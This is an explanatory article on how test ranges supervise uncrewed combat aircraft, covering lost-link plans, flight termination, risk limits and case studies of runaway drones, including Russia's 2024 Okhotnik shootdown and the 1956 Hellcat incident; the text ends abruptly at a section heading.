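# Human supervision and fail-safe arrangements in test flights of uncrewed combat aircraft

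## How uncrewed combat aircraft are kept under control in test flights

An uncrewed combat aircraft carries weapons or fights with no one aboard. A remote pilot flies some of these aircraft by radio. Others are semi-autonomous, meaning their own software flies them and carries out tasks that a human assigns and can change or stop. Such aircraft are most likely to behave unexpectedly during test flights, so test teams use several safeguards on each flight, including closed airspace, human controllers, accompanying aircraft, emergency plans stored aboard and equipment that can destroy the aircraft. Some of these safeguards are overrides, which let a human or a simpler trusted system take control from the software flying the aircraft or end the flight.

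Suppose a test jet stops responding to radio commands while flying at 720 km/h towards the edge of the test range, 60 km away. It will cross the edge in five minutes. If the people on the ground destroy it at a height of 10 km, the wreck will fall for about 45 seconds and travel about 9 km forward, ignoring air resistance. To keep the wreck inside the range, they have to act within about four and a quarter minutes. In that time they must work out what has failed and decide whether to wait for the jet to come back under control or destroy a machine that may be working perfectly well.

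In the United States, the common rules for test flights of uncrewed combat aircraft come from the Range Commanders Council, through which the country's military test ranges agree on standards. Its *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) helps commanders decide whether to let a given aircraft fly on a given range. The Council wrote it mainly for experimental aircraft, because these have no airworthiness certificate for a commander to rely on instead. The guide is advisory, and each range has to write the criteria into its own regulations.

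### Four kinds of failure

A jet can stop doing what its operators want for quite different reasons, and the right response can depend on the cause.

The mildest case is the loss of the radio link to an aircraft whose engine, controls and software all still work. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001), which accompanied an earlier edition of the criteria, lists the usual causes: radio interference, flight beyond the horizon, a part of the airframe that comes between the antennas, a failed satellite link, or the loss of the ground control station. It also tells reviewers to ask whether a power failure in the ground station would reset all the flight readings to zero, which would make a working aircraft appear to have failed.

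Loss of control of the aircraft itself has a physical cause, such as a stuck servo (the motor that moves a control surface), ice building up on a wing, or the failure of both the generator and its backup battery. The radio may still work and deliver commands, but the aircraft does not respond or responds incorrectly. An emergency plan stored aboard is not much use, since the autopilot needs the same control surfaces as the operator.

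Software that flies well but does the wrong thing is hard to notice, because the aircraft can hold its height and speed, with the link up and the screens normal, while heading to the wrong place. The specialists of 2001 anticipated part of this problem. They listed unexpected reboots, disagreements between two navigation systems, and "software paths to unsafe state", though they classed reboots and unsafe software states as contributing factors, alongside operator fatigue. By 2018 the Range Commanders Council required a hazard analysis to cover software explicitly. It still calls a runaway "undirected flight", defined as powered flight in which the aircraft does not respond to its operator. That definition does not cover a semi-autonomous aircraft that accepts every command but, between commands, pursues a task in a way its designers never intended. One remedy is runtime assurance, in which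 a simple, trusted monitor replaces the software's commands before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. Testers used it on the AI-flown X-62A.

An aircraft that receives a wrong human command carries it out as given. Someone may set the altimeter to the wrong air pressure, enter a false coordinate, plan a route lower than a radio mast, or make a mistake while handing control from one pilot to another. The Range Commanders Council listed "long / boring mission" among the causes of operator fatigue. An error can also have no effect until later in the flight. If a planner enters a bad emergency route before take-off, nothing happens until the link drops and the aircraft follows that route into a hillside. The 2001 list includes this sequence, which an investigator could correctly classify as either lost link or human error.

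### Before take-off

Most of the work comes before the flight. The team that wants to fly must produce a hazard analysis that lists the single faults that could bring the aircraft down and the common-cause failures, in which one fault or event disables several safeguards at once. The Range Commanders Council ranks the remedies for each hazard in a fixed order taken from a Pentagon safety standard. The first choice is to eliminate the hazard by changing the design or the test. Safety devices come next, then warning devices, and finally procedures and training. Relying on the operator to notice and react falls into this last category, however skilled the operator is. The Council added that nobody should rely on procedures and training alone against a high-risk hazard.

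Ground tests then check whether the safeguards would work on the day. The Council's review questions from 2001 are very specific:

- Does the radio signal that would end the flight arrive with at least 12 decibels to spare, about sixteen times the power the receiver needs?
- Does that receiver have its own battery?
- From every point on the planned route, does the path home cross a town, a mountain or an airspace boundary?
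- If another team on the range is jamming satellite navigation that day, can the aircraft still find its way back?

Engineers also run the flight software in a simulator, where they can repeatedly cut the link or feed in false sensor readings without losing an aircraft. But a simulator reproduces only the failures somebody thought of. The Range Commanders Council treats unknown dangers as a hazard in their own right, since an aircraft with few flight hours may have dangers and operating limits that nobody has identified yet. The test team must plan for unexpected behaviour, change or drop the test, or get the responsible official to accept the risk of a specific outcome.

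That official is normally the range commander. The Range Commanders Council's *User Guide for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations on the National Ranges* (2019) gives commanders the final say over every operation on their ranges. The range safety office reviews the analysis and can ask for more safeguards, but it only advises the commander. A commander may accept a risk above the normal limits if the national need justifies it, but must document the decision, preferably before the flight.

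### Closed airspace and the people in charge of it

US ranges test these aircraft in restricted areas over land or in warning areas that begin three nautical miles off the coast. In the strictest arrangement, the range admits only aircraft that take part in the test and briefs all their crews. This keeps other people away from the test aircraft but does not prevent the test aircraft from leaving the area.

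The range needs a containment boundary, a line that neither the aircraft nor its debris must cross, and some means of enforcing it. The Range Commanders Council suggested first checking whether the aircraft can fly as far as the edge of the empty area. A small drone with little fuel may not be able to, but a combat jet nearly always can, so radar has to follow it. Where air traffic controllers cannot track an aircraft that could leave the area, the Council wants the range to verify other barriers before take-off, such as a backup radio link, a routine that flies the aircraft home, or a geofence (a boundary programmed into the aircraft's navigation software). Controllers and operators must also have one procedure ready for a runaway aircraft inside the closed airspace and another for one that is leaving it.

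During the flight, the operator commands the aircraft, a test director coordinates the operator, the other crews and air traffic control, and the controllers keep aircraft apart. The Range Commanders Council also requires safety monitors who can stop the test if the team breaks its own rules or the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. Stopping a test usually means only ordering the aircraft home. The range safety officer can go further and end a flight that endangers people. NASA trains its own staff for this work, and *Revised Range Flight Safety Course for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Now Available* (2023) announces a revised course that gives more space to the officer's role and the day of the flight.

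If every reading comes from the aircraft's own transmitter, a lost link leaves all these people without information just when they have to decide what to do. The Council therefore asks ranges to check that radar, cameras and other range instruments provide an independent view good enough to support a decision to abort, bring the aircraft home or end the flight.

### What a chase aircraft does

Some of that independent view comes from a chase aircraft, a crewed aircraft that flies near the test aircraft to observe it, warn controllers and keep other aircraft away. The test aircraft has no pilot on board to look out, and its cameras cover only part of the sky. Other pilots may also fail to spot a small drone. The Range Commanders Council lists a chase aircraft among the remedies for both problems, mainly for flights in airspace shared with other aircraft.

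A pilot flying alongside can also report problems that no sensor transmits, such as smoke, leaking fuel, a loose panel, or a rudder that stays still when the data on the ground show it moving. These reports matter most in the first minute after the jet stops responding, when the operator cannot tell from a blank screen whether the link has been lost or the aircraft is badly damaged. The chase pilot can see whether the jet is flying level and has turned onto its emergency route, or is rolling over with a jammed control surface.

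The chase pilot cannot fly the drone and can only advise the people on the ground, who make the decisions. The safeguard is also easy to lose, because a chase aircraft can run short of fuel or lose sight of the drone in cloud. The Council requires ranges to plan for a chase crew that can no longer follow the drone, and for one that can follow it but has lost radio contact with the controllers.

Most chase aircraft are unarmed. The Council's definition of the role describes an observer and does not call for weapons. A live missile is a hazard from the moment the ground crew loads it, and it would duplicate, less reliably, a job that the range can give to equipment inside the test aircraft. Many chase aircraft are also trainers or test aircraft that could not easily carry a missile. A fighter armed to shoot down the uncrewed aircraft is an escort fighter, and its crew has a different job, even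 if it looks identical to a chase aircraft from the ground.

On 5 May 2021 Major Nathan McCaskey, a test pilot with the US Air Force's 96th Test Wing, flew an F-16 beside a UTAP-22 over the Gulf of Mexico. The UTAP-22 is an uncrewed jet, which engineers had modified to fly autonomously for the Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Attritable Aircraft Experiment ("attritable" means cheap enough for its owner to afford losses). The date comes from the caption to a photograph of the flight, the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous UTAP-22 aircraft* (2021). The caption to another Air Force photograph, *autonomous UTAP-22 aircraft*, gives the date as 5 May 2020, but both image numbers begin with 210505, so 2021 is very probably right.

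According to the U.S. Air Force, no crewed fighter in the history of the Department of Defense had flown closer to an uncrewed aircraft under autonomous control, though it gave no distance. Flying this close also puts the observing pilot at risk. Two human pilots in formation brief their turns beforehand and can talk during the flight. The observing F-16 pilot had to rely on what the engineers told him the software would do, which the flight was meant to test. Flying farther away makes a collision less likely but a loose panel harder to see.

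### When the aircraft is on its own

When an aircraft loses its link to the operators, it follows a lost-link plan, a set of manoeuvres it carries out by itself. A typical plan takes it to a chosen point, where it circles until the operators regain contact. Humans have no authority over the aircraft at this stage, having exercised it earlier when they wrote and approved the plan. The Range Commanders Council asks the range to verify that the plan keeps the aircraft inside its boundary and height limits. The Fire Scout, X-47B and Reaper have all had to follow such plans after real link losses.

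If the plan fails, or the aircraft was never able to follow it, the range safety officer can use the flight termination system. This equipment is separate from the normal controls and ends the flight on command or when a preset condition is met. Some systems are fail-safe, meaning that a failure leads to the state chosen in advance as the least dangerous. If such a termination system loses power or its radio signal, it ends the flight. Whether that is the least dangerous outcome depends on what is below the aircraft. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), which covers missiles and space launches, gives termination as an example of a safety measure that creates its own risk. Ending a flight over a busy road may kill people whom the aircraft would otherwise have passed over. The Council wants ranges to calculate this risk before the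 flight and write their termination rules accordingly, because there is too little time to calculate it during an emergency.

None of these safeguards works against every kind of failure:

| Failure | Ordinary command from the operator | Lost-link plan | Flight termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link, healthy aircraft | Does not arrive | Works, if the plan is sound | Works if its own radio path survives, but destroys a healthy aircraft |
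| Loss of control of the aircraft | Arrives, but the aircraft cannot carry it out | Fails for the same reason | Works, unless the same fault has disabled it |
| Software does the wrong thing | Works, if someone notices in time and the software accepts it | Does not start, because the link is intact | Works, if someone notices in time |
| Wrong human command | Works, if someone corrects the error | Does not start, or repeats the error | Works, but may itself be the wrong command |

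Bad software and bad commands, the two lower rows, are harder to notice than a lost link or a jammed rudder because nothing visibly stops working. Every remedy for them depends on a person realising that an aircraft in good working order is doing the wrong thing.

As a last resort, a fighter can shoot down an uncrewed aircraft when every other safeguard has failed or was never fitted. A Russian escort fighter did this to an Okhotnik drone in 2024. The Range Commanders Council does not include this method in its list of safeguards for uncrewed aircraft, which includes termination systems, fly-home software, parachutes and the geography of the range. The omission is understandable, because an armed aircraft has to be close enough, its crew has to hit the target, and the wreckage falls wherever the interception takes place. The order to fire must also come from the military chain of command,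 not the range safety officer.

### How much danger to the public is acceptable

A commander who asks whether a flight is safe enough needs a number to compare with a limit. The usual one is expected casualties, the average number of people harmed per flight. In its simplest form it is a product of three terms:

**expected casualties = chance of an uncontrolled crash × lethal area × people per unit area**

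The lethal area is the ground where the falling aircraft would seriously hurt anyone standing on it. It grows with the size of the aircraft and the energy of the impact.

A hypothetical aircraft crashes out of control once in 1,000 flights and has a lethal area of 0.001 square kilometres, a square about 32 metres on a side. Over desert with 5 people per square kilometre, the expected casualties per flight are 0.001 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.000005, or five in a million flights. Over a city with 3,000 people per square kilometre, the same aircraft would cause 0.003 casualties per flight, or three in a thousand flights, which is 600 times the risk over desert.

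For uncrewed aircraft, the Range Commanders Council sets the limit at less than one casualty per million flight hours. In November 2023 the council still referred readers to the 2018 edition of the standard, and at the end of August 2026 the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center (TRMC) still listed the standard in its index, without an edition year. The limit is per flight hour and the formula is per flight, so the comparison depends on how long a flight lasts. For a one-hour flight, the risk is five times the limit over the desert and 3,000 times the limit over the city. To meet the limit on one-hour flights, the aircraft would have to crash less than once in 5,000 flights over the desert and less than once in three million over the city, and no prototype could realistically demonstrate the second rate.

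The Range Commanders Council also has a better-known limit for missiles, launches and re-entering spacecraft, which allows up to 0.0001 expected casualties among the general public per mission. The Council expressly excludes uncrewed aircraft from this standard, and applying it to an uncrewed jet would make the limit 100 times looser for a one-hour flight. The desert flight would then pass at one-twentieth of the limit, while the city flight would still fail at 30 times the limit.

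The Range Commanders Council justified the stricter figure partly by arguing that people already accept the risk from crewed aircraft passing overhead, so uncrewed aircraft should expose them to no more. It cited a precedent from 1949, when Congress was setting up a missile range in Florida and the legislative record promised that tests would be "no more dangerous than conventional airplanes flying overhead". The Council conceded that this promise was meant to calm the public, not to set a future standard. It also relied on a Navy scale that defines "improbable" as less than one incident per million flight hours. These arguments support a round number of about that size but do not establish an exact limit. The number has since stayed the same, but the limit has become stricter because the Council counted only deaths in 2001 and also counts serious injuries in the 2018 edition.

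A termination system that works 99 times in 100 and always drops the aircraft on empty ground would cut the desert flight's expected casualties to 0.00000005, a twentieth of the limit for a one-hour flight. The city flight would still be 30 times above the limit, even if there were empty ground to aim for. These figures assume that the termination system fails independently of whatever crippled the aircraft. If one loss of control in ten also disables the termination system, through a shared battery for example, the desert figure rises about elevenfold, to slightly over half the limit. The 99 per cent reliability figure does not account for such shared failures.

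Testers know least about the first term of the formula. Even for rocket launches, the Range Commanders Council warns that the uncertainty in a computed risk can span several orders of magnitude, and a new uncrewed fighter may have flown only a handful of times. Where there are no data, the Council lets a range keep flights over sparsely populated land and judge by qualitative methods that the risk is negligible. Although the invented desert flight fails on its computed risk, a similar aircraft with no data might therefore pass.

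Ranges address this problem through the last term, the number of people in the area. They can use patrols, fences or video cameras to establish that an area is empty, even though nobody can state a prototype's crash rate with much confidence. If there are no people, the product is zero whatever the crash rate. The Range Commanders Council therefore described containment as the usual choice for flight tests and for aircraft whose chance of failure nobody can predict. The product stays at zero as long as the aircraft remains over the empty area, which is why the four and a quarter minutes available to the jet 60 km from the edge matter.

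## The Russian Okhotnik drone shot down by its escort in 2024

On 5 October 2024, a Russian S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") combat drone flew across the front line in eastern Ukraine, followed by a crewed fighter. The drone was one of a handful of prototypes from the aircraft maker Sukhoi. The fighter shot it down with a missile over a populated area, rather than the empty land usually chosen for test ranges. The wreckage fell in and around the Ukrainian-held town of Kostiantynivka, where Ukrainian forces could recover it.

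### The drone and the fighter it was meant to work with

The Okhotnik is a flying wing, an aircraft without a tail or a separate fuselage. It is about 14 metres long and 20 metres across and weighs more than 20 tonnes. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* compares its size to that of a fighter jet. It first flew on 3 August 2019. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) lists several weapons trials that Russian state media reported over the next three years: simulated air-to-air missile shots, then unguided bomb drops, then guided missile launches.

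Russia plans to use the Okhotnik together with the Su-57, its most modern crewed fighter. The drone would fly ahead and send back sensor data so the fighter's pilot can find targets from farther away. According to reports from 2021, the defence ministry intended to add Okhotniks to Su-57 squadrons. A Su-57 near an Okhotnik is therefore not unusual, and may be there as an exercise partner, an observer or an armed guard.

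In autumn 2021, the test pilot Yevgeny Frolov said that future Okhotniks would be able to return to base after losing contact with their pilot, according to Frontliner's *The downed Russian Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik-B drone in Ukraine*. Russia has not said whether the aircraft it lost in 2024 had this ability.

### What the video and the wreck establish

People on the ground filmed two white vapour trails, one behind the other. A new streak ran from the rear aircraft into the one in front, followed by an orange flash. Other clips show the drone burning and spiralling down. The BBC places the shootdown about 20 km from the front line. *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024), published the same day by the defence news site TWZ, gives the distance as about 10 miles (16 km).

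At 720 km/h, a jet flying straight in from the front line covers 20 km in 100 seconds. If the Okhotnik flew that way, a missile fired two or three minutes earlier would have dropped the wreck on Russian-held ground. Its actual speed and course are not public, so this is only a rough estimate of how late the shot came.

The drone was beyond reasonable doubt an Okhotnik, since photographers recorded the wreckage in detail and Ukrainian forces carried away large pieces of it. The video is also good evidence that the missile came from the aircraft behind, but weaker evidence of what that aircraft was. In *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Jennings noted that the footage did not allow a positive identification as a Su-57. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Ukrainian News' *The newest russian S-70 Okhotnik aircraft destroyed over Ukraine* said that the pursuing aircraft had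 two engines and the one that fell had one, but most Russian fighters have two engines, as do Ukraine's Su-27s.

The best evidence that the escort was a Su-57 is a post on Fighterbomber, a Telegram channel with close ties to Russian aircrews. Its author complained that Russia could have lost "the Su-57 escort" as well as the drone. He had no obvious motive to invent a detail that embarrassed his own side, so the identification is probable, though it depends heavily on one anonymous writer.

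Ukrainian officials first said their forces had shot down the aircraft. Serhiy Horbunov, head of Kostiantynivka's military administration, announced that a Russian aircraft had come down, and Espreso's *Ukrainian forces down Russian aircraft in Kostiantynivka, Donetsk region* (2024) reported that Ukrainian forces had shot down a Su-25, a crewed attack jet. A source in Ukraine's Defence Forces later attributed the loss to Russian "friendly fire", according to EurAsian Times' *BIG SHOCK! Russian Su-57 “Shoots Down” Its Buddy Hunter S-70 Okhotnik*.

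Neither government had officially explained the event when the BBC and Janes reported on it. The closest thing to an official Russian account comes from unnamed defence ministry officials quoted by Russian news channels. They said that the drone had malfunctioned during a test and evaluation flight and that the crewed aircraft accompanying it had shot it down "for safety reasons".

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published an analysis of the wreck's supply chains in November 2024. It listed parts from American, German and Swiss companies, dozens of them by the count in TWZ's *Russia’s S-70 Hunter Flying Wing Drone Downed In Ukraine*. In a statement quoted in Ukrinform's *Western components found in Russia's latest Okhotnik drone*, the directorate said that the Okhotnik "was downed" but did not say who shot it down. The list of microchips does not help explain why the drone crossed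 the front. Fifteen months after the loss, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s $15 million stealth drone is back* still described the cause as a closely held secret in Moscow.

### Why the drone went astray

The Okhotnik was still at high altitude and leaving a vapour trail when the missile hit it. A jammed control surface or a dead engine therefore seems less likely than a broken radio link, false navigation data or a software fault, which would all look the same from the ground.

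The unnamed officials described an internal fault, and several Russian military bloggers agreed that the drone's command system had failed. The blogger behind Fighterbomber did not claim to know the cause. He hoped that some component had failed or that "the UAV's brains went crazy for their own reasons", because he feared that Ukraine had taken control of the drone. His uncertainty suggests that even a well-connected Russian writer could not tell that day whether the cause was a hardware fault, a software fault or a hijacking.

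Jamming is just as plausible. Analysts cited by the BBC thought the Russians had most likely lost control, possibly because of Ukrainian electronic warfare, and Euromaidan Press adds that a jammer could have disrupted either the radio link or the navigation system. If it disrupted both, this common-cause failure would have deprived the drone of its operators' commands and of the position data it needed to fly home by itself. That would explain why a drone with a working lost-link plan kept flying the wrong way. But the analysts inferred jamming from the location and cited no recorded signal, and a missing or badly written plan would have had the same result.

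Some Russian sources said instead that the fighter pilot made a mistake. According to the commentator Yevgeny Damantsev, cited by www1.ru (2024), the data channel between the two aircraft failed, and the fighter accidentally destroyed the drone with a short-range R-74M missile. DefenseMirror's *Russian S-70 “Okhotnik” Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024) said the faulty link made the drone look like an enemy. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank cited by Business Insider, found Russian sources describing the shootdown both as an accident and as a deliberate act to keep the drone out of Ukrainian hands.

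A broken data link could have led to either version of events, but they differ over whether the pilot knew what he was firing at. He probably did, because he was following closely enough to use what looked like a short-range missile, and a tailless flying wing 20 metres across resembles nothing that Ukraine flies. If he was escorting the drone, he also knew what it was. This is not proof, since a pilot can fire on a radar contact or a heat source without seeing its shape. The later Ukrainian account uses the term "friendly fire", but this does not settle the question, because the term can mean an accident or any shot by one's own side.

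DefenseMirror also reported the theory that a Ukrainian Su-27 fired the missile, which is hard to reconcile with the Russian bloggers' admissions and Ukraine's later account. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*, a former Pentagon official raised the possibility that Russia might have staged the event to plant a misleading aircraft on Western analysts, though he thought this unlikely. Russia would have had to risk one of its roughly 30 Su-57s inside Ukrainian air defences.

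Most likely, the operators lost control of the drone for some unknown reason and a Russian pilot then destroyed it deliberately. Public evidence does not support a more detailed account. OECD's *Russian AI-Controlled Stealth Drone Malfunctions and is Destroyed Over Ukraine* (2024), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classes the loss as an AI incident because the S-70 is an AI system and its malfunction led to its destruction. By that standard, a fault unrelated to AI, such as a broken antenna cable, would also count. The OECD warns that entries in the database do not represent its official views.

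### A test flight with a bomb aboard

Photographs of the wreck show the nose of a UMPB D-30SN, a winged bomb that glides to its target using satellite and inertial navigation. Jennings took the weapon as a sign that the Okhotnik was flying combat missions, which seems to contradict the officials who spoke of a test.

TWZ's *Russia’s S-70 Hunter Drone Was Armed When Shot Down By Friendly Fighter* (2024) considered whether the bomb could have come from somewhere else, such as a Russian strike on the crash site. It found no reports of a glide-bomb attack there and doubted that Russian forces could have aimed one so quickly. It also seems improbable that the drone crossed the border by accident during an ordinary trial. The Okhotniks' usual base, Akhtubinsk, is about 365 miles (590 km) from the fighting, and Russia has little reason to run a non-combat test with live bombs next to a front line.

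The two descriptions are compatible if Russia was testing the drone in combat. Bloggers spoke of a "combat evaluation". The blogger Fighterbomber expected the flight test centre to take the blame, which makes sense only if the centre was responsible for the flight, and shrugged off the loss with "That's what tests are for". VPK.name's *Стало известно о боевых операциях ведомого беспилотника Су-57* relays a report in the newspaper Izvestia that the Okhotnik is in state trials and may take part in experimental combat operations. 112.ua's *What was found in the downed Russian UAV S-70 'Okhotnik'* reports Ukrainian intelligence's claim that Russia has used these drones to bomb civilian infrastructure, though the wreck at Kostiantynivka is evidence of only one armed flight.

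A combat trial lacks most of the conditions that make the risks of a test flight acceptable. Nobody can close the airspace over a battlefield, and both armies routinely jam radio signals. The front line marks where the drone must not crash, but it is a poor containment boundary if the mission takes the aircraft up to or across it. The drone also carried a bomb, so whoever planned the flight intended, or at least allowed for, a weapon release while they were still learning whether they could control the aircraft.

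### Protecting people or protecting secrets

The unnamed officials said the pilot fired for safety. Most outside analysts think he fired to stop Ukraine from capturing the drone. A commander would make different choices depending on which aim he had, even though he would call it destroying a runaway aircraft in either case.

If the aim of shooting down a drone is safety, the decision depends on how the number of people under it now compares with the number it would reach later. The best time to fire is when the ground below is empty, and if the drone is heading for open country, letting it fly until its fuel runs out may be safest. If the aim is to protect secrets, the decision depends on who holds the ground and how much of the aircraft will survive the fall. The best time to fire is then before the drone crosses the front, even if people live below. After it has crossed, firing can only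 reduce what the enemy recovers.

Secrecy is a much better explanation than safety for why Russia risked a Su-57 and its pilot over enemy air defences to shoot down the Okhotnik. TWZ pointed to the American RQ-170, a stealth drone that Iran captured in 2011, as the kind of loss that Russia would have wanted to avoid. The safety explanation has some merit, because the Okhotnik was carrying at least one bomb and, with a claimed range of 6,000 km, could have flown across Ukraine and come down in a neighbouring country. But it was moving away from Russian-held territory, and most of the people in its path were Ukrainians, in a region that Russian forces were already bombing. It is hard to believe that a Russian commander took such a risk to protect them.

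If the aim was to keep the drone's design secret, the shootdown largely failed. A short-range missile can bring down an aircraft and still leave its parts recognisable. The outer wing landed almost whole, and the engine was crushed but mostly in one piece. Ukrainian soldiers took the wing away within hours. The Independent reported that Russia then fired an Iskander ballistic missile at the crash site to destroy the rest, though TWZ treated that strike as unconfirmed. In any case, the Ukrainians had already removed important parts.

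The shot also failed to protect people on the ground, or protected them only by luck. Horbunov said that debris had fallen on a district of private homes and damaged several of them, but that nobody was hurt. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* described photographs of charred remains on a house that had caught fire. The Ukrainian officer who counted the engines believed the drone had come down with full fuel tanks.

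The missile removed the danger to everyone farther along the drone's path but increased it for people in the streets below. Expected casualties are the probability of a crash at a given spot multiplied by the lethal area and the population density. Before the pilot fires, that probability is small; afterwards it is practically one. With a lethal area of 0.001 square kilometres and a hypothetical 1,000 people per square kilometre, the expected result is then one person seriously hurt. A 20-tonne aircraft that breaks up in the air with fuel and a bomb aboard could easily endanger a larger area, though people in a front-line town may have left or be sheltering in cellars.

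### Whether the escort had orders to fire

Russian forces may have sent the Su-57 along from the start to shoot the drone down if it stopped responding to commands, or they may have improvised after it strayed. TWZ considered both possibilities. It described fighters ready to destroy a stray drone as "a normal contingency" for such tests, although the American criteria for test ranges do not list them among their safeguards. It also thought the Su-57 might have raced in from well behind. American commanders had ordered their own runaway drones shot down in 1956 and 2009, so there were precedents for the idea.

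A former senior US Air Force official, judging from the outside, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Russians had probably lost control of the drone and then "sent a Su-57 to shoot it down". But accounts from the Russian side suggest that the fighter was already flying with the drone. The unnamed officials spoke of an accompanying aircraft, and Fighterbomber's author called it an escort. The Ukrainian aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi suggested to the BBC that the fighter may have been relaying radio signals from a ground station to extend the drone's range. If so, its pilot would have been among the first to find out that the drone had stopped responding.

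The Su-57's presence does not show that its pilot had an order to destroy the drone. The missile he fired is not evidence of his purpose either, because any Su-57 near the front would carry missiles to defend itself. The late timing suggests there was no clear standing order, since such an order would sensibly have set a line on the Russian side of the front. Perhaps there was a line and the pilot spent the time trying to restore contact, as the BBC thought possible. He may also have had to ask a superior for permission while the drone flew on. No public document establishes what his orders were, but the name "escort fighter" fits what the aircraft did.

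Unlike every other way of stopping the drone, the fighter did not depend on the Okhotnik's radio, navigation or software, so it could shoot the drone down even if those had failed. However, its pilot had to follow the drone into range of Ukrainian air defences, and Fighterbomber was angrier about that than about the loss of the drone.

### The programme since the loss

Russian officials had been promising the Okhotnik to the armed forces for years. In May 2022 Sergei Chemezov, head of the state arms group Rostec, told President Putin that series production would begin in 2023 (Rostec press release, 2022). The date then moved to the second half of 2024. Earlier in 2024 Rostec's deputy head, Vladimir Artyakov, was still describing "preliminary testing" and preparations for a pilot batch, according to *Russia's New S-70 Okhotnik Stealth Drone Might Actually Happen* in The National Interest.

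Analysts found an Okhotnik in satellite images of the Akhtubinsk test centre on 22 April, 27 August and 14 October 2025. Euromaidan Press concluded that Russia had resumed testing and was keeping the drone inside its own airspace. That conclusion is reasonable, although an aircraft parked outdoors is only indirect evidence of flying. The number of aircraft left is less clear. Euromaidan Press wrote that Russia had lost one of two flyable prototypes, while Trench Art's *Russia’s Stealth Drone Is Flying Again*, an almost identical article, puts the loss at one of four. Ukrainian intelligence also counted four, at about 15 million dollars each.

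In October 2025 www1.ru (2025) reported, citing another Russian website, that mass production had begun. Nothing since has confirmed this. Großwald's *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik*, which the defence newsletter updated in July 2026, found that neither series production nor full operational capability had "visibly materialised". Izvestia expected the drone to enter service "in the coming years".

On 19 May 2026, Russia flew the Su-57D, a two-seat version of the Su-57 fighter. According to Army Recognition's *Russia flies new Su-57D twin-seat stealth fighter* (2026), the second crew member would control future Okhotniks, among other duties. The drone would then have a nearby human supervisor who does not also have to fly a fighter. A nearby transmitter is harder to jam than a distant one, but the second crew member can do no more than a ground operator about a fault in the drone's own receiver or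 software.

In August 2026 Sukhoi's director, Mikhail Strelets, said that the Su-57D would also test combat artificial intelligence. MiGFlug's *Russia Says Its Two-Seat Su-57 Will Fly Combat AI* (2026) points out that this claim came from a state company on state television. In September Sukhoi's chief test pilot, Sergey Bogdan, praised relatively cheap stealth drones, quite different from the 20-tonne Okhotnik, that a Su-57 launches in flight to carry munitions to their target (Kazakov, 2026, *Богдан рассказал о преимуществах стелс-беспилотников для запуска с Су-57*).

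## Two earlier orders to shoot down a runaway drone: California 1956 and Afghanistan 2009

American commanders twice sent fighters to shoot down one of their own runaway drones before Russia lost its Okhotnik in 2024. In August 1956, two jet interceptors fired 208 rockets at a drone converted from an old propeller aircraft over southern California and failed to bring it down. In September 2009, a fighter crippled a Reaper, an armed drone, with a single missile over northern Afghanistan, and the drone's operators then regained control of it. Both drones flew at roughly 300 km/h, so speed alone cannot explain why only the second attempt worked.

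### The Hellcat turns towards Los Angeles

The Hellcat was a Navy fighter of the Second World War. The Navy had converted this one, an F6F-5K, to fly by radio control as an unarmed target for missile tests, and had painted it red so that other pilots would see it. Its operators planned to fly it from Point Mugu, on the coast north-west of Los Angeles, out to sea, where a missile would destroy it. According to Cougar News, which published a local history of the incident, ground operators controlled the drone at take-off and a crewed "mother plane" was to take over once it was airborne.

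The drone took off at 11:34 on the morning of 16 August. Soon afterwards it stopped responding and began a climbing turn to the south-east at full power. *The Battle of Palmdale*, published in the magazine Pageant in spring 1957, gives its speed as about 180 mph (290 km/h). Los Angeles was 50 miles (80 km) away, or about 17 minutes at that speed. Experts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* suspected that either the ground transmitter or the aircraft's receiver had failed. Either fault would have left the engine and control surfaces working, which is consistent with the drone staying in the air for more than two hours.

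The Navy had never had such an emergency in ten years and more than a thousand drone launches, but it had armed the mother plane in case one occurred. The pilot, Lieutenant Commander J. J. Kurowski, fired all 200 of his machine-gun rounds and missed. He was allowed to fire only over water, and the drone was heading for the shore. His aircraft was also barely faster than the drone, so he could not quickly get back into position after a miss. Pageant is the only source for these details, but it named the pilot and relayed the Navy's explanation. Kurowski then kept following the drone to warn other aircraft away, which is the job of a chase aircraft.

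### Waiting for open country

The Navy then called the Air Force base at Oxnard, about 8 km away. Two F-89D Scorpions, twin-engined jets that defended the coast against bombers, were in the air three minutes after the alarm. First Lieutenants Hans Einstein and Richard Hurliman flew them, each with a radar operator behind him. Each jet carried 104 unguided Mighty Mouse rockets, 7 cm across and 1.5 metres long, and had no gun.

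The crews caught up with the Hellcat at 30,000 feet (9,100 metres), near its maximum altitude, where it could have stalled in the thin air at any moment and spun into the suburbs. Shooting it down there would also have sent it into the suburbs, so the crews followed it and waited for empty ground. Accounts differ on the early part of the route. Cougar News reports that the jets trailed the drone across Los Angeles, while the Los Angeles Times reports that it was circling near Santa Paula, to the north-west, when the crews ran to their aircraft. The drone then flew over Fillmore and Frazier Park towards the Antelope Valley, which was mostly desert.

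Shooting over the desert was safer but also less necessary, because a drone that kept going would run out of fuel and probably crash where nobody lived. If it turned back, it might come down in the city, and the crews would have missed their best chance to shoot it down. Einstein and Hurliman circled and asked the Navy for instructions. The Air Force later said that the decision to fire came from both the air and the ground, so it is hard to tell who would have been held responsible. The drone turned back, and it was passing Castaic on its way towards Los Angeles when the crews fired their first rockets.

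### Why all 208 rockets missed

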